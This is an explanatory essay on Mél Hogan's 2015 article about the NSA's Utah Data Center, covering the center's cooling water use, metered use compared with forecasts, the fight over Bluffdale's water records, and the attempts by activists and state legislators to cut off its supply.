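# Mél Hogan's "Data flows and water woes" (2015) and the water use of the NSA's Utah Data Center

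## The article's argument and method

*Data Flows and Water Woes* (2015), an article by the media scholar Mél Hogan in the academic journal *Big Data & Society*, examines the Utah Data Center, a data storage facility that the US National Security Agency (NSA) runs at Camp Williams in Bluffdale, Utah. Hogan, who then taught communication at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago, argues that nobody can understand mass surveillance apart from the buildings, land and water that sustain it. Hogan focuses on water because the center's servers need it for cooling and Utah is one of the driest states in the country. The account below is based on the article's published abstract, an interview with Hogan that the digital labor researcher Sarah T. Roberts (2015) published under the same title on the journal's blog, and related writing.

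### The center and its cooling water

The NSA and the US Army Corps of Engineers broke ground on the data center at Camp Williams, a National Guard post, in January 2011. The NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) described a facility of one million square feet that would support the intelligence agencies' work on cyber security. By the time The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) reported on its completion, the price was $1.5 billion. About a tenth of the floor space was for servers, and analysts at other sites were to have real-time access to the stored data. The newspaper expected a quiet start that fall, while the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *NSA Utah Data Center, Utah* dates the opening to 2014. The center is also called Bumblehive.

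The data center's storage capacity is classified. In Michigan Public's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013), William Binney, a former NSA technical director turned whistleblower, put it at five zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The Center for Land Use Interpretation writes of "a few yottabytes", which would be several hundred times as much.

The center was months from opening when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began leaking classified documents in 2013. News reports based on them revealed that the agency was collecting data about Americans' domestic phone calls and could tap into social media platforms. A year earlier, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, had told a reporter that the Utah center would not hold data on US citizens. After the leaks, few critics accepted this without evidence, and people came to picture the center, a large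 windowless complex beside a highway, when they thought about mass surveillance.

The center needs 65 megawatts of power, enough for 65,000 homes, and uses water to remove heat from its machines, which would fail without constant cooling. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes a common cooling design. Air or liquid carries heat from the server racks to a heat exchanger, where a closed loop of chilled water absorbs it. A chiller transfers the heat to another stream of water, which runs to the top of an outdoor cooling tower and falls through a rising draft of air. Part of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest recirculates. The operator has to keep replacing the water lost to this evaporative cooling. The Utah design includes large air and water cooling arrays, according to Army Corps information in The Salt Lake Tribune.

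Operators accept the loss of water because it saves electricity. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, cite a company's planned campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand during the summer peak by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling, which uses no water. They also estimate that US data centers evaporate about three quarters of the water they withdraw, against roughly 12 percent for other users of public water systems. Households lose less because most of the water they use goes down a drain and can be used again by someone else.

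### From surveillance to water

Hogan starts from the claim that surveillance depends on physical places. Intercepting, storing and processing communications takes buildings full of machines, and Hogan writes in the abstract that surveillance and privacy "can never be disconnected from the material infrastructures" behind them. Hogan adds that these infrastructures "render natural" mass surveillance. This seems to mean that once a billion-dollar archive exists, collecting everything starts to look normal, and no longer like a decision somebody made.

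Such places in turn depend on what their surroundings can supply. The Utah center has its own power substation, and it needed a water line. The writer Ingrid Burrington, who visited the area for Nextgov's *Why Is NSA's Largest Data Center in the Middle of a Desert?* (2015), reports that Bluffdale officials hoped the new line would also bring real-estate development. But Harvey Davis, the NSA's director for installations and logistics, told Michigan Public that cheap and available power had put Utah at the top of the list, which complicates an argument about water. The center's need for water was more a consequence of the site than a reason for choosing it, and engineers can usually reduce water use by using more electricity. Surveillance requires some way to get rid of heat, but it needs Utah's water because of choices about design and location. Hogan's case is stronger if read as being about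 those choices, because people can contest them.

The data center's dependence on water is easy to see in a dry state. Few people notice another large customer on the electricity grid, but during a drought residents know that water is short, so a facility that needs millions of gallons is conspicuous even if its work is secret.

Hogan then moves from visibility to politics. The center gets its water through public infrastructure, so public bodies have some say over the terms, and by the time of the article activists had already tried to have the supply cut off. The abstract is worded carefully. It credits campaigners by saying that water "has been constructed as the main tool for activism", and it expresses only a hope that water "may eventually" change how the public thinks about Big Data. In the interview Hogan was bolder and said that the anti-surveillance activists had demonstrated that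 understanding resource policy and communications policy together "allows for powerful action and intervention". The political conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps, because a facility's dependence on a resource can be plain to everyone and still lie beyond the legal reach of those who object to it. Only the record of the campaigns can settle whether it did in Utah.

### What new materialism adds

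Hogan calls the approach "a new materialist line of questioning". New materialism is a family of theories that treat matter, such as water, as helping to shape events and not only as a passive resource. Coole and Frost, who edited the collection *New Materialisms*, find that writers across the field conceive of matter as "lively or exhibiting agency". The online almanac New Materialism traces one version to the political theorist Jane Bennett, who ascribes agency to food, rubbish and the electricity grid.

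Water has agency in this sense if events would have gone differently had it behaved differently; it does not need intentions. Water in a cooling tower evaporates, so it must be continually replaced. The new supply comes through pipes that somebody owns, and water is scarce in Utah. As a result, the NSA had a supplier to bargain with, Bluffdale had a large customer, and protesters had a target. If the center had relied on dry cooling, there would have been little water for anyone to threaten to shut off.

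The theory does not fit easily with a critique of the NSA. In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett favors a politics that puts less effort into blaming individuals and more into tracing the many forces behind events. Hogan, however, refers in the interview to "unlawful surveillance activities", which implies that someone is responsible for them. Most of the argument about sites and resources does not depend on the concept of agency and could be made in an ordinary study of who controls a utility. Hogan seems aware of the risk of an empty gesture, and told Roberts that it is not enough to observe "that water is matter, and that matter matters", so the argument needed a concrete example.

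The theory does offer a parallel between wastefulness and surveillance, which Hogan calls "guiding ideologies" in the interview. Hogan likens the failure to treat the environment as finite to the compulsion to track all human activity. Both assume that there is no limit worth respecting, whether on what people may draw from a river or on what an agency may keep. Binney's estimate illustrates the second assumption. He thought five zettabytes could hold about a hundred years of the world's communications, with plenty of space to spare. The NSA had already broken ground on another center, in Maryland, before the one in Utah opened.

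Burrington made much the same comparison in Nextgov a few months after the interview. She likens the reasoning behind putting a giant archive in a desert, and expecting it to stop terrorism, to the reasoning behind building a city like Las Vegas in one. She also traces the history behind the comparison from the Mormon migration of 1847 through the Homestead Act of 1862 to the federal irrigation projects that followed the Reclamation Act of 1902. That history explains a good deal about why Utah uses so much water, but less about why the NSA collects so much data. An agency could cool its servers without evaporating water and still store everything, or delete most of its files and still waste water, so the comparison is best taken as an interpretation of two attitudes and not as a finding that one produces the other.

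### One site and many companies

In the abstract, Hogan describes the NSA's surveillance as "already imbricated", or overlapping, with social media companies, and also questions how corporate data centers affect landscapes and local economies. The Snowden documents are one reason to include companies in the argument. If the NSA can tap into social media platforms, some of what it gathers began as data that people gave to a company, and an account of where surveillance happens has to include that company's servers.

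Hogan's interest in the companies themselves predates the article. *Facebook Data Storage Centers as the Archive's Underbelly* (Hogan, 2013) asked what kinds of servers lie behind a site with about a billion profiles. The interview with Roberts describes the Utah center as "just one site illustrative of a much larger phenomenon", and criticizes Facebook, Apple and Google for publicity about renewable energy that draws attention away from rising consumption and from the water and energy sources behind that consumption. Marshall (2021), in *From Proving Ground to Bumblehive*, points out that Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the intelligence community each have a massive data center just south of Salt Lake City.

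The data that the NSA and the companies share is a good reason to study them together, but it isn't evidence that their buildings use water in similar ways. Cooling designs vary with climate, available space and the local price of power and water, so generalizing from Bluffdale to corporate data centers requires evidence from those centers.

### Evidence and method

Judging by the abstract and the interview, the article's method is a theoretical reading of a single site. Hogan told Roberts that information about the center came from a spoof of an NSA website, news stories about activists, and the Snowden archive. The activists tried to shut off the center's water, flew an airship over the site, and adopted the highway that leads to it. Hogan was explaining how anyone learns about a facility whose owner avoids attention, so the article's sources may differ from this list.

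Leaked documents can establish what the NSA was collecting, and news reports can establish what protesters did and how officials responded. A parody is evidence of how critics imagined the center, but weak evidence of how its water system worked. None of these sources is a utility's record of the water delivered to the center.

A study built this way can show a connection between an intelligence agency's archive and a small city's water, and that scholars have neglected a question. Scholars had in fact paid little attention to data centers' water use. Masanet dates the first work on their water footprint, meaning their total water use including the water used to generate their electricity, to 2015, the year of Hogan's article. He counts 31 large-scale estimates since then, nine in ten of them from 2023 or later. But a reading of this kind cannot establish how much water the Utah center uses,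 which requires metered records, or whether the center is typical. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) counts 48 operating data centers in Utah alone, with Bluffdale among the places where they cluster, and one case reveals little about how much they vary.

### From Sealand to Bluffdale

Hogan wrote about the Utah center before focusing on water. The essay *'Bumblehive' and 'Sealand'*, published on the site Culture Digitally in November 2013, compares the center with Sealand, a disused anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea whose owner declared it a country. In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, Grimmelmann (2012) recounts how a British court acquitted the owner of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform stood outside territorial waters, and how a startup named HavenCo moved servers there in 2000 to create a "data haven"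 beyond the reach of governments. The venture failed repeatedly. Its revival in 2013 as a supposed refuge from the NSA prompted Hogan's essay.

Most of that essay consists of questions, such as how location shapes what is politically possible and what it means that people cannot get to the servers that hold their data. Hogan already treats the physical housing of data as political and uses an image from the spoof NSA site, but does not mention the center's water use.

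Hogan expanded the comparison into *Information Ownership and Materiality in an Age of Big Data Surveillance* (2015), written with Tamara Shepherd of the London School of Economics. In the abstract, as it appears in Illinois Tech's *Assistant Professor of Communication Mél Hogan Published in Journal of Information Policy*, they ask whether data havens, local servers and offline storage could give people secure control of their own data. They argue that technical capacity now determines who owns data, when social norms or legal deliberation should. They propose several policies but doubt that any would be enough against an agency like the NSA.

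That doubt may help explain the appeal of water. Sealand offered individuals a place where they could in theory move their files out of reach, while a water supply gives a whole community leverage without requiring it to get inside the building or win an argument about encryption. Between the 2013 essay and the 2015 article, Utah's legislature considered a bill to restrict the center's water, so Hogan could write about a real attempt to use this leverage.

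### Pasek's objection

Anne Pasek raises a friendly but serious objection to the emphasis on place in *Managing Carbon and Data Flows* (2019), an essay in an issue of *Culture Machine* that Hogan edited with Asta Vonderau. Pasek observes that media scholars tend to begin with a data center and its surroundings, but cloud companies do not see their business that way. Microsoft's data center in Boydton, Virginia, dwarfs the town next to it, but to Microsoft it is one of more than 50 interchangeable data centers.

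The company manages its carbon emissions on the same principle. Pasek calls this "fungible mediation", which means turning local relations into generic units that a company can buy and sell at a distance. Microsoft offsets emissions with projects in 26 countries, such as a forest in Chile where a conservation group canceled a logging road. It also buys renewable energy certificates. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity that entered a grid, possibly a distant one. A company that buys enough of them may legally call itself fully renewable even if its servers run on a grid that relies heavily on coal. If a critic goes to Boydton and adds up the emissions there, Microsoft can reply that they have already been canceled out on its global ledger. Pasek cites Hogan's article among works that see data infrastructure as a return to territorial power. She asks scholars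 to also notice when circulation complicates that picture, so that they have both "a view from the ground and a view from the clouds".

The objection also applies to the NSA. Davis remarked in 2013 that analysts "don't particularly care from whence the data came", and the Utah center was one of six major hubs. If hubs can substitute for one another, pressure over water in Bluffdale might lead the NSA to move some servers without reducing surveillance, although relocating a facility of that size would be slow.

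Pasek still wants critics to pay attention to place. Her remedy is to hold each data center accountable to the community around it and to refuse substitutes, which is close to what Hogan wants. Hogan's focus on water also has an advantage over a focus on carbon. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it enters the atmosphere, so there is at least a physical basis for trading it, but water saved in Virginia doesn't relieve a shortage in a dry Utah basin. Han and colleagues note that data centers have no "national reservoir" to draw on and that moving water over long distances is generally not viable.

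This answer covers only the water a data center uses on site. Guidi and Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, mapped water consumption for 472 very large US facilities and attributed three quarters of it to electricity generation. The burden of cooling falls mostly on stressed basins in the West and the south-central states, much as Hogan's example would suggest. The burden of generation falls heavily on a few eastern grid regions that burn a lot of fossil fuel, and just 3 of the 24 grid authorities account for 59 percent of it. These proportions may not hold for the NSA's center, which is a government site with its own design. But Hogan's abstract mentions only the water that cools the servers, and a critic who considers only that water will miss whatever the power plants consume.

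## How much water the center has used

Hogan's abstract refers to "the million of gallons of water it requires daily" to cool the Utah Data Center's servers. The phrase contains an error and could mean one million or several million gallons a day, but both figures are too high. According to city utility records, the center has recently averaged about 345,000 gallons a day. It used less in 2013 and 2014, the period covered by the first water bills that Bluffdale released, after a dispute with The Salt Lake Tribune.

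The claim was common. In March 2014, weeks before those bills became public, TheBlaze made much the same claim in a caption to a photograph of the center in *Why the NSA Tried to Keep Its Water Use a Secret*.

### Forecasts and meter readings

The high numbers began as forecasts. KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* gives the earliest estimate as 1,200 gallons a minute, or about 1.7 million a day, and adds that newer estimates were closer to half that. Bluffdale's mayor, Derk Timothy, said the center could use up to 1.2 million gallons a day at maximum capacity, according to FOX 13's *Bluffdale to recycle millions of gallons of water used by NSA* (2014). The Army Corps of Engineers predicted a million gallons a day, according to an Associated Press story on KSL.

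Bluffdale buys all its drinking water from a regional wholesaler, the Jordan Valley Water Conservancy District (City of Bluffdale, 2022). Alan Packard, the district's chief engineer, told KSL that the district was planning for the center to use 1,000 to 2,000 acre-feet a year, though he expected it to take several years to reach that level. An acre-foot is about 325,851 gallons, so the top of his range is close to what a pipe would deliver at 1,200 gallons a minute all year.

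The meter readings were much lower. FOX 13's *Bluffdale releases water bill for NSA data center* reported a high of 6.2 million gallons in July 2013, and the city manager, Mark Reid, said the center usually used two to four million a month. The Tribune found a new high of 6.6 million gallons in August 2014, according to an Associated Press report reposted as *(Much) More water to cool servers means (much) more personal data* (2015). Salt Lake City Weekly's *Water Water* repeats the August figure and gives an average monthly bill of $36,417.

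Use then grew to more than 128 million gallons between June 2021 and May 2022, including nearly 13 million in May alone, according to *Yes, data centers use a lot of water*, a Tribune article in the Standard-Examiner. From October 2024 to September 2025, the center used more than 126 million gallons, according to records the Tribune and Grist requested from municipal suppliers for every known data center in Utah.

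| Forecast or metered use | Gallons per day | Share of the earliest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest forecast (1,200 gallons a minute) | 1,728,000 | 100% |
| Mayor's figure for maximum capacity | 1,200,000 | 69% |
| Army Corps forecast | 1,000,000 | 58% |
| Water district's planning range | 893,000–1,785,000 | 52–103% |
| Metered, July 2013 | 200,000 | 12% |
| Metered, August 2014 | 213,000 | 12% |
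| Metered, June 2021–May 2022 | 351,000 | 20% |
| Metered, May 2022 alone | 419,000 | 24% |
| Metered, October 2024–September 2025 | 345,000 | 20% |

Recent use is a fifth of the earliest forecast and about a third of what the Army Corps predicted. These are averages over a month or a year, so the center could have used far more on a few hot days.

### Why the forecasts were so high

Mark Monroe, chief technology officer of the data center design firm DLB Associates, told Data Center Knowledge (2014) that engineers "calculate the usage on the hottest hour of the hottest day", assume that every server is running, and size the supply for that moment. Average use might be only 20 to 30 percent of this design peak, he said, even in a fully loaded data center.

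The difference is so large because a center of this kind does not always need to evaporate water. When the outside air is cool enough, it can carry the heat away, which engineers call economization or free cooling. Monroe pointed out that Utah is cool for most of the year and that even summer nights allow several hours of cooling without water. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) also finds that water demand at evaporatively cooled centers follows the temperature through the day and the seasons. The design peak does not describe a center's daily use, but it still matters to a utility because many communities lack spare capacity on the hottest days, as Han and colleagues found.

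Monroe's rule fits the later records well. Under it, a fully loaded center would average between about 346,000 and 518,000 gallons a day if the design peak was 1.7 million, or between 240,000 and 360,000 if the peak was 1.2 million. Metered use since 2021 falls within the lower range and at the very bottom of the higher one.

The first bills, for two to four million gallons a month, work out to only about 66,000 to 132,000 gallons a day, well below either range the rule gives. Even in July 2013, when use should have been above the yearly average, the center took just 200,000 gallons a day. Monroe and James Bamford, who has written several books on the NSA, both thought the center was probably not running at full capacity. Electrical problems had delayed the opening planned for October 2013, and the NSA would not tell the Associated Press whether the center was working. Timothy didn't know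 either, and told FOX 13, "We don't ask that question because they wouldn't even tell us."

The payments also suggest that the center used less water than its contractual minimum covered. In July 2013 the NSA paid that minimum, $28,596, according to a Tribune report quoted in *Water tips the use of Power in NSA Utah Data Center* (2014). Timothy put the price at about $2 per 1,000 gallons. If he was right, the payment would have covered some 14 million gallons that month, more than twice what the center took. That would be about 460,000 gallons a day, so the minimum seems to have been based on average use at full load rather than on the design peak. However, this estimate depends on one remark about price, and Reid had told FOX 13 that the amounts on the released bill did not match the agency's actual rate.

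Pete Ashdown, who ran the Utah internet provider XMission, asked by contrast why the center was using so much water if it was not fully operational, since an empty warehouse needs no cooling. XMission had used 115,000 gallons in the previous month to cool a data center of 10,000 square feet. The NSA's server halls cover ten times that area, so at XMission's rate they would have needed 1.15 million gallons a month. They were using two to four million.

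Some of that water probably did not go to servers. The center used 3.8 million gallons in January 2012, when it was still under construction, and only 58,000 that April. Construction and equipment tests may explain such swings. The winter bills also fit poorly with Monroe's account, because use rose from 3.8 million gallons in December 2013 to 4.9 million in January 2014, when free cooling should have been easiest.

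Bamford doubted that the original estimates were wrong, since the government had built many data centers and could judge how much water one would need. Later records suggest that he was only partly right. Use rose after 2014, most likely because the NSA filled more of the building with working machines, but a decade later it was still far below a million gallons a day.

A rough calculation also suggests that the earliest forecast was high even for peak use. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A center running at 65 megawatts turns 1.56 million kilowatt-hours of electricity into heat each day, and removing that heat by evaporation alone would take about 620,000 gallons. Cooling towers must also discharge some water, because minerals build up as the rest evaporates. If a quarter of the supply were discharged, the total would be around 830,000 gallons a day,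 close to the halved estimate that KSL mentioned. The original 1.7 million may have included a safety margin or room to expand. Recent use is about 40 percent of an 830,000-gallon peak. This is more than Monroe's rule would predict, so the center may now be running a heavy load or may evaporate water for more of the year than he assumed.

### The water that comes back

City officials also stressed in 2014 that Bluffdale was reusing some of the center's water. Timothy said that the NSA would otherwise have had to pay the sewer district an impact fee, and that the city offered to take the water back for less. Bluffdale built a two-million-gallon tank, used the returned water on a park outside city hall, and planned to extend the system to residential lawns.

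This reuse affects how much water the center consumes, but it cannot explain why the bills were lower than the forecasts, because the meter measures water entering the center. The NSA told the Standard-Examiner that it had returned more than 34.5 million gallons between June 2021 and May 2022, about 27 percent of its supply. The water went to Bluffdale in summer and to the Jordan River in winter. By that account, the center consumed about 256,000 gallons a day, compared with the 351,000 on the meter. No outside measurement confirms the NSA's figure, but some return flow is to be expected. The Congressional Research Service explains that operators discharge cooling water once its mineral content gets too high.

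Water that the city spreads on grass mostly evaporates too, but it can replace water that Bluffdale would otherwise have needed to find elsewhere. The 126 million gallons that Grist says the center "consumed" is the amount delivered, including any water the center later sent back.

### Compared with other users in Utah

The center's use of 126 million gallons a year is around 390 acre-feet, enough for the indoor needs of nearly 800 Utah households, according to Grist. The slightly larger total for 2021–22 would have supplied nearly 2,100 residents at Utah's high rate of use, the Standard-Examiner calculated, or almost 2,800 at Nevada's lower rate. Bluffdale had about 20,000 water customers at the time, so the center used roughly as much water as a tenth more people would have.

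The center's water use looks small compared with other uses in Utah. Packard had said that 1,000 acre-feet would be about 1 percent of the district's demand, so 390 acre-feet would be around 0.4 percent. Sand Hollow Resort, which has the golf course that uses the most water in southern Utah, used 307 million gallons in a year, more than twice as much as the NSA. Ben Abbott, an ecologist at Brigham Young University who campaigns to refill the Great Salt Lake, told Grist that data centers still use far less water than the state's lawns and farms. He thought their use deserved attention but didn't think it "should start our hair on fire".

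The center compares much less favorably with other data centers. In KUER's *Wasatch Front data centers are thirsty for water* (2022), the Tribune reporter Leia Larsen said the NSA's used the most water among them. In the 2024–25 records, Aligned Data Centers used 80 million gallons at one site and 47.4 million at another, and eBay used 19.5 million. Meta's much larger campus in Eagle Mountain used 35.1 million in 2024, according to Deseret News (2026). The DataBank campus, also in Bluffdale, used 7.7 million gallons, though it has about 2.5 times as much data center space as the NSA. The NSA used roughly 40 times as much water per square foot of that space.

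Climate cannot explain a difference between two sites in the same city. Computing load might explain part of it, since floor area does not measure how hard the machines are working, but cooling design matters a great deal. Novva, a data center in nearby West Jordan, removes heat through closed pipes and uses fans to draw in outside air when it is cool enough. The campus used three million gallons in 2024–25, two thirds of it on landscaping. Novva's chief executive, Wes Swenson, estimates that evaporative cooling would have used around 250 million gallons, though he concedes that his system needs more electricity. Energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told Deseret News that "Averages don't mean anything" for data centers' water use because so much depends on design and location.

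People still have to request records to learn how much water the NSA's center uses. Since July 2026, the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting* rules have required reports from data centers that intend to draw at least 75 acre-feet a year. The NSA's center draws about five times that amount, but the rules apply only to new projects.

### A smaller quantity and the same dependence

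The records weaken any version of Hogan's argument that relies on volume. Closing the center would save a noticeable amount of water for Bluffdale but would do little for a state in drought. The statement in the abstract could be defended as a loose description of how much water the center's supply was built to deliver, but not of what its servers need each day.

The center still depends on local water at the corrected figure of 345,000 gallons a day, because a cooling tower fails without water whether it uses that much or 1.7 million. Bluffdale and the NSA planned for this dependence. In 2014 the city was building a second water line to the center for emergencies, and the data center project had already helped to pay for a three-million-gallon drinking-water tank. If nobody else drew on it, a full tank would last the center about nine days at the recent rate of use, or less than two days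 at 1.7 million gallons a day.

In 2022 the NSA told the Standard-Examiner that it was working to replace evaporative systems with dry coolers, which would reduce this dependence. By September 2025 the center's annual use had fallen by only about 2 percent.

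## Campaigns over the center's water supply

Two disputes over the Utah Data Center's water overlapped in the winter of 2013–14. A newspaper reporter wanted to know how much water Bluffdale was selling to the NSA, while a coalition of activists wanted the state to make the city stop selling it. The reporter won within four months, but the activists never got a floor vote. Hogan's abstract calls water "the main tool for activism" in this case, which describes the activists' attempt more accurately than its results.

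### The records dispute

In December 2013, Nate Carlisle, who covered the military for The Salt Lake Tribune, asked Bluffdale for the center's water records under Utah's open-records law. The city refused. Officials cited a statute that shields records whose release could endanger government property or programs, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2014). They also said the NSA did not want the figures disclosed.

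The agency gave its reasons in a letter from David Sherman, its associate director for policy and records, which appears in Gizmodo's *Why the NSA Is Even Keeping Its Water Bill a Secret*. Sherman argued that anyone who knew how fast the center used water could work out its computing power, and from that how much intelligence the agency was collecting and keeping. His argument is reasonable up to a point, because water use depends on how much heat the servers give off, but there are many ways to cool a data center. Koomey, the energy researcher, told Wired that nobody could derive solid numbers without knowing more about the building, according to Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data*.

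Sherman was partly right that the water bills would disclose something about a secret site. Monroe and Bamford inferred from them that the center was probably not running at full capacity, but this fell far short of an estimate of how much intelligence the agency held.

Carlisle appealed to the State Records Committee. He argued that people in the nation's second-driest state had a right to an account of their water, and that the records would also show how much revenue the city earned from the deal. He considered the NSA's objection irrelevant because Bluffdale had created and held the records. He told Data Center Dynamics that the figures were also part of a "larger discussion about the National Security Agency and its role in Utah".

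At the hearing in March 2014, the city attorney, Vaughn Pickell, argued that releasing the data would violate federal law. The committee voted 5–0 to order the release. Ernest Rowley, who represented local governments on the panel and made the motion, said, "It is the public's water," according to Gizmodo's *The NSA Has Been Ordered To Disclose How Much Water It Uses*. Patricia Smith-Mansfield, the governor's designee, did not think disclosure would put the NSA at risk, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *Committee orders Bluffdale to release NSA data center water records*.

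This is the best evidence for Hogan's reading. A state panel had no authority over the NSA's files, but the center bought its water from a city, and Utah law governs city files. Outsiders therefore had a legal way to learn something about the center that the agency wanted to keep secret.

Within weeks of this victory, Bluffdale's council voted unanimously to hear records appeals itself instead of sending them to the state committee, so later requesters could challenge its decisions only in court. State law allowed the change. According to an Associated Press story, KSL's *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*, Pickell said that the change had nothing to do with the Tribune's request and copied a faster procedure from West Valley City. Claire Geddes, a longtime government watchdog, replied that most people cannot afford to go to court.

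### Bluffdale's bargain

The dispute over the center's water records grew out of a dispute over its water rate. In November 2013 the Tribune revealed that Bluffdale had agreed to charge the NSA $2.05 per 1,000 gallons, regardless of use. Other large customers paid $3.25 per 1,000 gallons for use above 100,000 gallons a month. The Washington Examiner's summary of that report, *Utah town gave NSA a deal on water*, put the possible savings for the NSA and federal taxpayers at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The difference in rates would come to about $440,000 a year at a million gallons a day, or about $150,000 at the center's recent use of 126 million gallons a year.

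Bluffdale took a risk to get the contract by issuing $3.5 million in bonds to help pay for water lines, hoping that businesses would move to a part of the city then covered in sagebrush. The main pipeline was expected to cost $10 million, and the city planned to contribute a little over $1 million to make the pipes large enough to serve its residents too. Mark Reid, the city manager, said in KSL's *Bluffdale could see growth thanks to the NSA* that the city would probably never have paid to lay pipes that far itself. The deal was a plausible bargain for a small city and had little to do with anyone's opinion of surveillance.

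For the early years, the bills that Carlisle obtained make it hard to sustain critics' charge that the low rate was a subsidy for spying, because the contract set a minimum monthly payment. In July 2013 that minimum worked out to about $4.60 per 1,000 gallons. In January 2014 the NSA paid about $32,000, or roughly $6.50 per 1,000. Both prices are well above the ordinary rate for large users. With minimums of that size, the agency would have paid less per gallon than an ordinary large customer only if it used nine or ten million gallons a month, and even at its August 2014 peak it used far less.

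### OffNow and the 2014 bill

The OffNow coalition tried to cut off the center's water. Its organizers, the Tenth Amendment Center (a states' rights group) and the Bill of Rights Defense Committee (a civil liberties group), drafted a model law, the Fourth Amendment Protection Act, to stop states and cities from supplying the NSA with resources. The aim was to make domestic surveillance harder and more expensive, as In These Times' *Cutting Power to the NSA* explains, and lawmakers in Utah and 15 other states introduced versions of the law. The campaign also targeted electricity, according to WBUR's *'Turn Off The Water' Says Coalition Against NSA Spying* (2014).

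OffNow relied on the anti-commandeering doctrine, a constitutional principle under which the federal government can run its own programs in a state but cannot order the state to run them. The Tenth Amendment Center traces the doctrine to *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), in which Justice Joseph Story held that a state could not block the return of people who had escaped slavery but did not have to assist. Some northern states then refused to let slave catchers use their jails. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot compel state officers to carry out a federal regulatory program. The Tenth Amendment Center argued that states are likewise free to withhold water. The NSA had to negotiate for its supply, which implies that Bluffdale could have refused, and a state that controls its cities can refuse for them.

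Andrew Kloster of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the plan unconstitutional. He cited *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank, and argued that states have no right to discriminate against federal agencies. OffNow's supporters answered that declining to sell water, unlike imposing a tax, is not active interference.

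In *Obstacles Loom for States' Proposed "Fourth Amendment Protection" Laws*, Knapp (2015) thought the bills would probably lose in court. Federal law overrides a state law that obstructs Congress's purposes, and courts are especially willing to find such a conflict when national security is involved. The Utah bill's stated purpose was to deny support to surveillance agencies. Knapp thought it would be safer to let the water contract lapse, because Congress might have trouble forcing anyone to renew it. Congress could still try to take the water rights by eminent domain or attach conditions to federal funding. This was awkward for the campaign because Bluffdale, which was best placed to end the contract lawfully, had bonds to repay and wanted the customer. Some legislators were willing to act, but their legal ground was less secure.

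Marc Roberts, a Republican state representative, introduced the Utah version as HB 161 in 2014. Under the bill, no city could give "material support or assistance in any form" to an agency that collected Americans' data without their consent or a specific warrant. A city that disobeyed would lose state funds, and any citizen could sue to enforce the law, according to *HB161* (2014), a statement of support from the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah.

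Roberts's bill would have let Bluffdale's existing financial agreements run their course, so it would not have cut off the water at once. The mayor, Derk Timothy, told a television reporter that the contract lasted "in perpetuity" and that both sides had negotiated in good faith. But the Tenth Amendment Center (2013) reported that documents Libertas obtained gave the contract a term of ten years from September 30, 2011, after which it could continue without further notice. The bill would have blocked that continuation, so the center might have kept its supply until 2021.

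The Utah Office of the Legislative Fiscal Analyst's *Fiscal Note* (2014) found that the bill would have little effect on the state budget if it applied only to the NSA, but that Utah could lose $1.85 billion a year in federal funds if its wording also covered other federal agencies. According to the Utah House of Representatives' *Notice of Bill Returned to Rules Committee* (2014), the House Revenue and Taxation Committee voted 11 to 1 on March 7, with four members absent, to send the bill back for further study. The bill died six days later.

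A second committee discussed a similar bill that November. The Salt Lake Tribune (2014) reported no outright opposition, but some members were uneasy about the state telling cities who could buy their water, and they asked Roberts to define more precisely whom the bill would affect. Representative Roger Barrus said he did not want to subsidize the NSA "on the back of our citizens". Roberts tried again in 2015 with HB 150, after the governor expressed support for the agency's work in Utah. The legislature never considered the bill, according to Libertas Institute's *HB150*. The contract's ten-year term ended in September 2021, and the center has continued to use water since then.

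### The airship and the highway

Opponents of the center also held protests unrelated to its water supply. On July 4, 2013, more than 50 people from across the political spectrum rallied near the site with Restore the Fourth, a group named after the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches (Grimmett, 2013, *Activists Rally Against NSA's New Utah Data Center*). After officials made them leave a vacant lot next to the center, the protesters moved to a nearby veterans' cemetery.

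Restore the Fourth then adopted two miles of Redwood Road near the center. It agreed to pick up trash at least three times a year for two years, according to KSL. Lorina Potter, an organizer, told the Press Herald that the group wanted to draw attention to the erosion of Fourth Amendment rights. An NSA spokeswoman replied, "Highway adoptions are not a part of NSA's federal mission."

On June 27, 2014, the environmental organization Greenpeace flew its 135-foot airship over the center with the Tenth Amendment Center and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The groups were protesting surveillance rather than the center's water use. The message on the airship was "NSA Illegal Spying Below", according to EFF's *Diverse Groups Fly Airship Over NSA's Utah Data Center*, and it directed people to a website that graded members of Congress on what they had done to restrain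 the agency.

### Water against surveillance

The terms of HB 161 show that its supporters objected to the NSA's surveillance rather than the center's water use. The bill would no longer have applied to the NSA if the agency had stopped collecting Americans' data without warrants, however much water the center used. It would also have forbidden cities to help the center in any other way, even if the center had switched to dry cooling. Joe Levi, a county Republican official, told the November hearing, "This is a bill about civil rights." Pete Ashdown, the internet provider who had questioned the early water bills, called the center "a stain" on Utah and its tech industry.

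Journalists gave more weight to scarcity than activists did. ThinkProgress' *NSA Tries To Keep Its Water Use A Secret* described the records dispute alongside a drought in which reservoirs were below normal for a third year, cities were fining people for wasting water on lawns, and some farmers were considering crops that need less water. Activists could use this argument too. Connor Boyack, the president of Libertas, told FOX 13 that people who live in a desert "should reject -- and not assist" spying on the innocent. His mention of the desert strengthens the case against the water sale, but his objection is still to the spying.

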